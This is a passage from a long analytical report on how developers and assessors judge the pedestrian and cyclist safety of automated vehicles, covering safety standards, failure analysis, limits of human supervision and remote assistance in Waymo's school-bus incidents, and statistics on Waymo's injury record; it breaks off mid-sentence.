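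A car that stops completely in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that tries to pull over may drag someone trapped underneath, as Cruise's taxi dragged a woman. The right response therefore depends on where the car is and what has just happened. An ordinary missed detection gives no warning, so it triggers none of these responses. Only a speed already suitable for the street, or another layer that detects the pedestrian or cyclist, can then offer protection. A human watching the road can be such a layer, with different weaknesses from the detector's.

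### What the safety standards require

Four documents shape how developers argue that these protections are enough. None of them requires lidar, and a developer can conform to all four without showing that its detector misses fewer than a given number of people.

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts (ISO, 2018). Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could control it. Suppose a loose cable cuts off the camera and the car does not brake for a cyclist in a city. The injury could be fatal and the situation is common. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, this hazard gets level C if an attentive driver could normally control it, and level D, which calls for the strictest engineering, if nobody can, as in a driverless car.

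A detector can fail to recognise a cyclist even when its cable is sound and nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this case. It requires developers to look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun, and then set a criterion for how much risk may remain. They must also evaluate scenarios they had not anticipated and keep watching for problems once customers use the function. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, including driver inattention, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

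ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both of these standards to learned components. Its additions include requirements for datasets throughout their life, a method for deriving safety requirements for a trained model, and repeated review of the safety argument during operation. ISO states that the uses of AI vary too much and change too fast for it to prescribe in detail how to make the remaining risk acceptable, so each project has to make its own safety argument.

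UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard assumes that no human supervises the driving. The organisation's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) excludes drivers' vigilance from the standard's scope and describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

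| Document | Main concern | What the developer must produce | What an assessor still has to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Parts that malfunction | Hazard ratings, safety goals and measures against faults | Misses by a detector without faults |
| ISO 21448 | Designs that work as intended but not well enough | Triggering conditions, a risk criterion and test evidence | Protection against cyberattack |
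| ISO/PAS 8800 | Learned components | Model and dataset requirements and an assurance argument | The hazard analysis of the whole vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles without human supervision | A complete safety case | Whether a supervising driver would pay attention |

A safety case might claim that a car detects cyclists in time on city streets, argue that two independent channels protect them, and offer test results for each channel as evidence. Separate results don't show that the channels are independent. If the argument multiplies the two miss rates, the evidence must also include a count of how often both channels missed the same cyclist. Without that count, the estimated rate of joint misses could be wrong by a factor of fifty.

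According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer does not have to reveal the technical content of that argument to the public or anyone else, and an assessment report states how far the safety case meets the standard without including the case itself. One kind of assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team judge its technical substance. A buyer shown a certificate of conformity should therefore ask to read the part of the safety case about pedestrians and cyclists, and have someone check the reasoning.

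### One row of a failure analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis is an older method, common in car manufacturing, in which a team asks what could go wrong at each step of a process. Schmitt and colleagues apply it to developing a learned detector instead of to the finished product. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the road, and list typical failures and remedies for each. The team rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number.

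Their paper gives no applied case, so the following row is an invented one, with ratings from 1 to 10.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Collect data |
| Failure | The training data contain few cyclists at dusk in the rain |
| Cause | The recording cars drove mainly on summer days |
| Effect | The detector misses a cyclist and the car does not brake |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 5 |
| Difficulty of detection | 8 |
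| Risk priority number | 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 |
| Action | Record at dusk in autumn rain, and test those cyclists as a separate slice |
| Number after the action | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 |

The failure is hard to detect because the test images probably came from the same summer drives as the training images. Cyclists missing from the training images would then be missing from the test as well, and the score would stay high. Schmitt and colleagues recommend an independently collected test set, which would reveal the gap.

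The severity stays at 10 because more training images do not make a collision less harmful. The final number is also not a probability. A fault that only annoys passengers could also score 90 (3 × 5 × 6), and a team that ranks faults by this number alone would give it as much attention as the collision. It is safer to review every row with the highest severity, whatever its total.

The method also examines failures one at a time, so a team using it can miss causes they share. If the supplier trained a backup camera detector on the same summer recordings, the team should enter that in the row as well. The team would then give the backup little credit for protecting the cyclist, but might give a good deal to a radar channel that needs no training images.

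### Aviation and rail

Aviation reached the limits of testing long before cars did. Popov and colleagues note that researchers showed in the 1990s that no practical amount of test flying could demonstrate the reliability civil aircraft need, which meant that much of the confidence in an aircraft had to come from its design. Regulators are now allowing machine-learned components into aviation slowly. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them, but excludes those that keep learning in service.

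Airliners also avoid much of the recognition problem, because their collision-avoidance equipment locates other aircraft from transponder replies and does not have to recognise them by sight.

Railways go further and keep trains apart without relying on a driver or camera to see them. Equipment on the track reports which sections are occupied, and fixed rules prevent signals from letting a train enter an occupied one. A train travelling at 160 km/h and slowing at 0.7 metres per second squared needs 1.4 kilometres to stop, usually too far for a driver or a camera to pick out a person in time. A learned obstacle detector can also add protection for trams or in depots, where speeds are low.

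Pedestrians carry no transponders and city streets have no fences, so cars cannot avoid relying on recognition in the same way. Carmakers can still adopt the rule against letting a detector learn in service, which Schmitt and colleagues also recommend for road vehicles, because a detector that changes after approval is no longer the one that was tested.

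## Deciding what the human is there to do

Because detectors sometimes miss people, most companies keep a human somewhere in the arrangement. "Human oversight" can mean any of four quite different jobs.

| Role | What the person does | How the person learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervisor | Watches the road throughout and corrects the machine | By noticing it unprompted |
| Emergency fallback | Does something else until an alert, then drives | From the machine's alert |
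| Remote adviser | Answers questions from a driverless vehicle | From the vehicle's question |
| Reviewer of recorded events | Studies recordings and gets faults corrected | From the recording, hours or weeks later |

A supervisor can, in principle, brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed. The fallback driver and the remote adviser wait for the software to request help, and a missed pedestrian would not normally trigger a request. A reviewer comes too late to help that pedestrian but may help protect others later. Protection against such misses therefore depends mainly on the supervisor, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

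### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double jump, and the watcher had to report each one. Watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that, although the signal was plainly visible and they had nothing else to do. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, most of the decline disappeared.

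Mackworth's signals came every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a modern driving system fails. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

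Suppose a driver's attention followed the same pattern as her car improved. The car's failures fall fiftyfold, from 50 to 1 per 100 encounters, but the failures she doesn't catch fall only about twelvefold, from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 encounters. Improving the car still makes the pair safer. But an assessor who measured the driver with the old car, and assumed that she still caught 93% of failures, would underestimate the remaining ones by a factor of more than four.

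Inattention is only part of the explanation, because even a perfectly attentive supervisor should need more convincing as the machine improves. Say the car has not yet slowed for a pedestrian, and that this sight is 50 times as likely when the system has failed as when it is merely braking late. If the system fails in 1 encounter in 100, the chance that it has failed now is

50/(50 + 99) = 34%

and the driver should brake. If it fails in 1 encounter in 100,000, the same sight means a failure only about once in 2,000 times. Experience has taught her to wait, and at 50 km/h each second of waiting uses up 14 metres.

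Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate, which are usually the hardest. Operators also lose skill through lack of practice, so they are poorly prepared for the difficult situations in which they have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Carmakers, by contrast, sell driver assistance to people who get no training in supervising it.

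A second task makes supervision much worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. Before the Tempe crash, Uber made the mistake of giving its operator a tablet to fill in while watching the road.

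### Drivers who look but do not act

Many cars now have a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead. This can catch a driver who is watching television, but not one who sees a hazard and trusts the car to handle it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour. The car then drove towards a stationary car or a large rubbish bag without braking. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

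Longer use seems to make drivers less attentive. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to volunteers for a month. Those with a Volvo that controlled both its steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, so the ratio is uncertain, but the increase is consistent with the laboratory work.

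*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) reports that two thirds of drivers fail to recognise risk just before a minor accident. The researchers collected 277 clips that drivers had posted online, in which cars under automated control weaved, chose a wrong lane, braked sharply or broke a traffic rule. Few of these events were accidents in the ordinary sense. The researchers picked 40 clips at random and ended each one 0.4 seconds before the event. Licensed drivers recruited online each watched one clip, imagining that they were supervising the car, and said whether they expected an emergency. Only 61 of the 189 usable responses (32%) were yes.

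This figure should not go into a safety case as a miss rate for supervising drivers. The participants sat at a computer, earned half a dollar and were in no danger. Some events may have given no visible warning 0.4 seconds earlier. Xiang and colleagues also included no clips from uneventful drives, so there is no false-alarm rate, and somebody who predicted an emergency every time would have scored 100%. However, the task was easier than real supervision in that participants knew they had to judge risk and watched for half a minute rather than an hour.

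The ratings in the same experiment are more useful to a designer. Participants rated an emergency as more likely when the car's display showed that it had misread the lane markings (4.78 on a seven-point scale) than when the display looked normal (3.94). When the display showed a wrongly recognised object, the rating was only 4.03. A supervisor may therefore need more than a picture of what the software has detected, because a wrong label or an empty space on the screen looks much like ordinary operation.

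### Giving the wheel back

An emergency fallback driver may read or watch a film until the car alerts them to take over. The usual measure of this arrangement is takeover time, from the alert to the driver's first action. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though averages in single experiments ranged from under a second to almost twenty. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. At 50 km/h, a car covers 37 metres in 2.7 seconds and needs another 14 to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, so the alert would have to come when the pedestrian was still 51 metres away. About half of drivers would need longer than a typical time, so an assessor should calculate this distance from the takeover times of slow drivers.

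A driver who has touched the pedal may also not yet be driving well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows the driver at least ten seconds to respond to an ordinary takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. It also restricts such systems to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. On a city street, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 139 metres in ten seconds, and few pedestrians make their intentions clear from that far away. A fallback driver can help when the car is nearing a motorway exit, or when a sensor has failed and the car can slow down gently, but she cannot protect someone stepping off a kerb.

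### The school buses of Austin

Remote assistance avoids the problem of takeover time if the car has already stopped and can wait for an answer. In the best documented failure of remote advice so far, Waymo's taxis in Austin, Texas, had stopped and were waiting for an answer. The events began several months earlier with a fault that involved no remote adviser.

American drivers must stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company's software included a feature to stop taxis from obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, taxis that had detected a school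 bus and stopped for it sometimes calculated that they were in its way and wrongly drove on past the stop arm.

In Atlanta that September, a Waymo taxi drove round a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By then, Waymo's monitoring had detected another case, from 22 September. Its engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more common, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

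On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its taxis had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one taxi that drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the incidents came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Installation took until 17 November, so some of those taxis may not yet have had the update, but in that case Waymo's assurance was premature.

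The district demanded that Waymo take its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka, the head of the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district reported that Waymo refused to suspend operations and that a 20th citation followed on 1 December. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day. The recall filing of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction, and links the fault to 12 citations but no collisions.

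By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, an increase of four in about four weeks of school. The rate may have fallen slightly from 1.5 a week, but a drop that small could easily be chance. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer expresses confidence that the company's taxis are safer around school buses than human drivers. To support that claim, Waymo would need to show how many stopped buses its taxis met, as well as how many they passed.

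### A wrong "No" from Michigan

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that names no probable cause, describes an incident involving a remote adviser. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

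The taxi's software sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent replied, a fourth car overtook the stopped taxi and passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles had now passed the bus without hitting anyone.

The signals were visible at the scene. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the taxi was facing the front of the bus. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the taxi behind the bus, which the NTSB's account contradicts.) The NTSB has not said what reached the agent's screen. A single still picture can catch a strobing light between flashes, and passing cars can briefly hide a stop arm. The NTSB also has not said how long the agent looked, how many other questions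 were waiting, or whether the agent could answer "I can't tell". Until it publishes these details, nobody can know whether the agent was careless or had a poor view.

The question was badly designed, whatever the picture showed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" was a correct answer if either was false. The software could not determine from that reply which of the two the agent doubted. The wrong "No" also sent an empty taxi past children boarding, which was far worse than a wrong "Yes" that would have kept it waiting until the bus moved off.

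The agent could also turn a correct decision into a wrong one, because the taxi had already stopped. Suppose the software wrongly drives past a fraction s of stopped buses on its own. When it does stop, it asks an agent in a fraction a of cases, and the agent wrongly answers "No" in a fraction h of those. Then

P(passes the bus) = s + (1 − s)ah

With s = 1%, a = 50% and h = 2%, the taxi passes 2% of stopped buses, twice as many as it would with no agent. The agent adds protection only if she can also stop a taxi that is about to pass a stopped bus, and in those cases she receives no query from the software.

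The agent was not an independent check on the evidence either. The agent saw what the taxi sent, when it sent it, and answered a question that Waymo's designers had written. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the taxi's question. If so, other drivers' lawbreaking had made the software less certain of a correct decision, and the same cars could easily have misled the agent too.

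Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic system's suggestions without enough checking, is another reason for caution. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with a simulated flying task and a computer aid that was usually right. Participants without the aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, and they followed its advice in 65% of the cases where it was wrong, although they had accurate instruments in front of them. Waymo's prompt did not recommend an answer, so the experiment doesn't explain the agent's "No". But the prompt was hardly neutral, because it arrived only when the software was uncertain and concerned a bus that other cars were ignoring.

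The November 2025 correction could not have prevented this error, because it did not address what a taxi should do after an agent gives a wrong answer. Waymo says it stopped the software from putting the flow of traffic ahead of waiting for the bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that on 25 March another taxi passed a bus that was loading children. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, describes a Senate investigation into how driverless-vehicle companies use remote staff.

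In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The problem therefore continued, although the correction may still have had some effect, since the fault had been widespread for only about two months before it and reports had nearly a year to accumulate afterwards. Waymo replied that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of buses correctly waited for, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a citation requires somebody to record and report the passing. The inquiry was still open on 20 November, when The Straits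 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two further recalls.

### Where people have prevented harm

Human supervisors do sometimes help, and the best evidence comes from Waymo's earlier test driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The simulations produced 29 contacts with another road user or object, and another 18 happened on the road. If the simulations are right, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. They could not have prevented some of the remaining 18, because another driver ran into the car.

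The company ran those simulations itself, and they depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Even if trained supervisors prevented only half of the 29 contacts, they clearly made the testing safer. Supervising was also their only job. Twenty-nine prevented contacts is one per 210,000 miles, so a private owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would prevent one about every 16 years, and would probably not keep watching as closely for that long.

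Pilots have recovered from worse failures when they had more time. In October 2008, false data led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the aircraft sharply downwards off Western Australia. It lost 650 feet in the first dive, from a height of 37,000 feet. The crew regained control and landed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted 119 people injured and none killed. The pilots had trained regularly for emergencies, and their altitude gave them time to work out what was happening. A driver ten metres from a pedestrian lacks both that training and the time to diagnose a failure.

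In many of the clips that Xiang and colleagues collected, the cars sounded a warning when they drifted in their lane, and drivers corrected the steering. This task suits a human supervisor because the fault is visible, the correction is simple, and a second or two is enough time to make it. Remote staff can also call the emergency services after a collision, as an agent did in the NTSB's Santa Monica case.

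Reviewers perhaps have their strongest record in the school-bus case. Every Austin school bus carries cameras that send suspected violations to a contractor, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, and the district passed the cases to the police. These recordings came from outside the taxi, so they did not depend on its software noticing a problem. Waymo's reviewers found the first case, and its engineers found the cause within weeks. But Waymo did not begin installing the correction until 44 days after that case, and its taxis kept passing buses in the meantime.

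Waymo's taxis also have to be compared with real drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars, and Education Week reports that some of the other security videos also show human drivers passing buses alongside Waymo's taxis. Putting a driver back in every taxi would therefore not guarantee that it waits for the bus.

### When a human role counts as protection

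An assessor can give a person credit in a safety case when that person has time, information, authority, a manageable workload and measured performance. A failure in any one of these can make the others ineffective.

The time available runs from when the person could first know of the hazard to the last moment when acting would help. It must be long enough for slow responders, not just average ones. In the Cruise dragging incident, the taxi moved off before remote staff had connected. Remote advice can therefore be relied on as a safeguard only if the vehicle stays still until the answer arrives and someone has shown that it is safe to wait there.

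The person needs some information that the detector's error does not affect. A supervisor looking through the windscreen has it, but a remote agent who sees only the software's boxes and labels does not, and live video will not help if it comes from a camera blocked by dirt. For a stopped bus, the designer could show the agent several seconds of video and ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing and whether its stop arm is out. The agent could also have the option to answer "cannot tell", which would keep the taxi waiting. Advice can also go out of date. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a taxi had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

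It should be easier for an agent to stop a taxi than to release it. One agent's word might be enough to hold a taxi, while releasing it from a possible school bus could require the agent and the software to agree, or a second agent who hasn't seen the first answer. Requiring agreement will delay other traffic somewhat, and a company should estimate and accept that delay in advance. Reviewers also need the authority to stop taxis. The district's reviewers had recorded the pattern by November but could not stop the taxis, and the passing on 12 January happened during the morning hours that the district had asked Waymo to avoid. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria should decide when a company stands down after documented violations, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its vehicles. A stand-down would have burdened passengers and Waymo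 over eight hours of every school day, but a limit agreed before the dispute would have been easier to defend than a refusal during it.

Workload is mostly a matter of queues. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 taxis sends one question per taxi per hour, and each takes an agent 20 seconds. The work alone keeps

3,000 × 20/3,600 = 16.7 agents

busy without a break. With 17 agents, any small rush builds a long queue, and questions about school buses do arrive in a rush, between seven and nine in the morning. An assessor should ask for waiting times and error rates in the busiest hour. For a supervising driver, the equivalent is a limit on the length of a shift and no second task.

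Companies measure human performance least. In airport security, a method called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. A remote assistance centre could likewise insert recorded scenes with known answers among its agents' ordinary questions. By the rule of three, agents would have to judge 3,000 scenes of active school buses without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that they wrongly say "No" to fewer than 1 in 1,000. The test scenes must also be about as rare among ordinary questions as real ones are, because an agent who saw a bus with flashing lights on half her screens would expect it and do better than usual. Nobody can safely stage failures on public roads to test a supervising driver, but a track test in which the car ignores an obstacle after a long, uneventful drive is a fairly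 close substitute.

A supplier without such measurements should claim no safety benefit from the person in the safety case, and should show that the car is safe enough without her.

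## Judging the injury record once the system is in service

Once an operator's vehicles have driven enough miles, it can report how many people they have hurt, a figure that no test provides. Waymo has published the most detailed record of this kind, and it reports that its driverless taxis injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would over the same distance. To judge such a claim, an assessor needs to know how many crashes it is based on and how the figure for human drivers was estimated.

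### From a percentage back to crashes

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with those of human drivers. Their peer-reviewed study reports 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist. They calculated the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven, for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. The largest reduction was 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), in collisions between vehicles at intersections. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

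Waymo has since extended the comparison on its data page to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It now reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or 87 fewer, and 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes, or 56 fewer. Those two numbers are enough to recover the counts behind them. If D is the difference and p the reduction as a fraction, then

expected crashes = D/p

observed crashes = D/p − D

For pedestrians, 87/0.93 is about 93, so human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes, while Waymo had 7. For cyclists, 56/0.86 is about 65, and Waymo had 9. Both pairs match a more detailed table on the same page. The intervals below are calculated from the counts, treating the expected number as exact.

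| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Seven crashes are enough to show a large difference when the expected number is 93, and two more would still have left a 90% reduction. But we can't draw conclusions about children, or about pedestrians at night, because each of those groups would contain only a handful of crashes. The earlier study relied on even fewer. At the same human rates per mile, 56.7 million miles would have produced about 19 pedestrian and 14 cyclist injury crashes, so its percentages probably came from two or three Waymo crashes of each kind.

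The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for error in the human figure. If 93 is too high, the whole interval is in the wrong place.

### Where the human figure comes from

Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the police count by 0.68. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate may not hold in a particular city, and it may also be wrong for pedestrians. But the correction makes less difference than one might expect. Without it, the expected numbers fall to 63 pedestrian and 44 cyclist crashes, and the reductions fall to 89% and 80%.

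The choice of area matters more. Waymo starts with crash rates for the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. This makes sense, because a taxi working in a crowded centre should not be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs. It also gives San Francisco a very high figure of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

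The human injury rate used for comparison can vary greatly with how it is calculated. In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated human crash rates for whole urban areas without correcting for under-reporting. The study is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. With Waymo's correction removed, the two sets of human injury rates agree closely in Phoenix (1.33 per million miles in both) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73), but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is 4.56 and theirs is 1.27.

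The lower figure is probably too low for this purpose, because its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding cities where Waymo's taxis did not drive during the study. It is harder to say whether Waymo's figure is too high, because its own researchers devised the weighting method. Comparing Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the lower figure, corrected as usual for under-reporting, gives a reduction of 64% instead of 90%.

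Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does. Both points are reasonable. As a rough test, suppose careful drivers injure pedestrians and cyclists at half the average rate. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's reductions would be 85% and 72%. Those would still be large improvements, but having a lower crash rate than careful drivers would not show that any particular crash was unavoidable.

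Another objection is that driverless taxis are often empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using federal reports on several companies' driverless vehicles. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. This is a serious problem for claims about injuries in general, but it hardly affects claims about pedestrians and cyclists, who can be hurt whether or not anyone is in the vehicle.

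### How far the independent evidence goes

Company authorship is a reason to check the figures, and Waymo has made this easier than most companies would. It takes its crashes from reports that it must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the list. Waymo alone supplies the mileage, but an error there would have to be very large to matter. If Waymo had overstated its distance by 10%, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes would fall from 93 to about 85, and the reduction would still be 92%. Missing crashes would affect the result more. Underreporting is a real risk, since regulators penalised Cruise for not fully reporting the 2023 dragging, but about 40 pedestrian injury crashes would have to be missing to bring Waymo's reduction down to 50%.

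Teoh and colleagues made the crash records of automated vehicles and human drivers comparable without using Waymo's correction for under-reporting. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They set aside about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because they were not on public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless taxis had 64 of these in 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers', with an interval of 60% to 75%.

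The human rate in that comparison combines four urban areas, weighted by the miles human drivers covered in each rather than the miles Waymo covered. Reweighting by Waymo's miles changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%, so the weighting does not explain the overall result.

For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the study's results are largely inconclusive. It found one pedestrian crash, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and three cyclist crashes, compared with two or three expected. Waymo's rate was 0.24 times the human rate for pedestrians (interval 0.03 to 1.69) and 1.19 times the human rate for cyclists (interval 0.38 to 3.69).

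The cyclist result is hard to reconcile with that of Kusano and colleagues, who studied nearly the same miles. They found an 82% reduction, or a rate 0.18 times the human one, which is below the lower end of the IIHS interval. Part of the difference may come from what the two studies counted, since a cyclist crash can warrant a police report without causing an injury, but the human benchmark probably explains more of it.

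The newer counts allow tests of both results against different benchmarks. The last row applies the police-reported rates from the IIHS study to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Human benchmark | Pedestrian crashes expected | Reduction | Cyclist crashes expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 93 | 93% | 65 | 86% |
| Without the under-reporting correction | 63 | 89% | 44 | 80% |
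| Half the published rate | 47 | 85% | 33 | 72% |
| IIHS rates for whole urban areas | 23 | 69% | 14 | 34% |

The IIHS row is deliberately harsh on Waymo. It leaves out unreported human crashes, and only 12% of its human miles were driven in the San Francisco area, compared with 30% of Waymo's. Even so, Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes are fewer than the 23 expected by a statistically significant margin. The difference between its 9 cyclist crashes and the 14 expected is not statistically significant and could be chance. The evidence that Waymo injures fewer pedestrians is therefore strong, but the evidence for cyclists is good only if Waymo's benchmark is roughly right. The most useful check would be an independent benchmark for the streets where its taxis drive.

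Such a benchmark would still miss some harm to cyclists. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. A cyclist who falls while swerving round a taxi stopped in a bike lane would not appear on either side of the comparison.

The IIHS study is also only partly independent of Waymo. The institute paid for it, but it relies on Waymo's mileage data and the companies' own descriptions, and two of its authors have worked with Waymo researchers to publish guidance on such comparisons. This is normal in a small field, but nobody has yet produced a result from data that Waymo did not supply.

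### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

In 2023, about 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one death per 440 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

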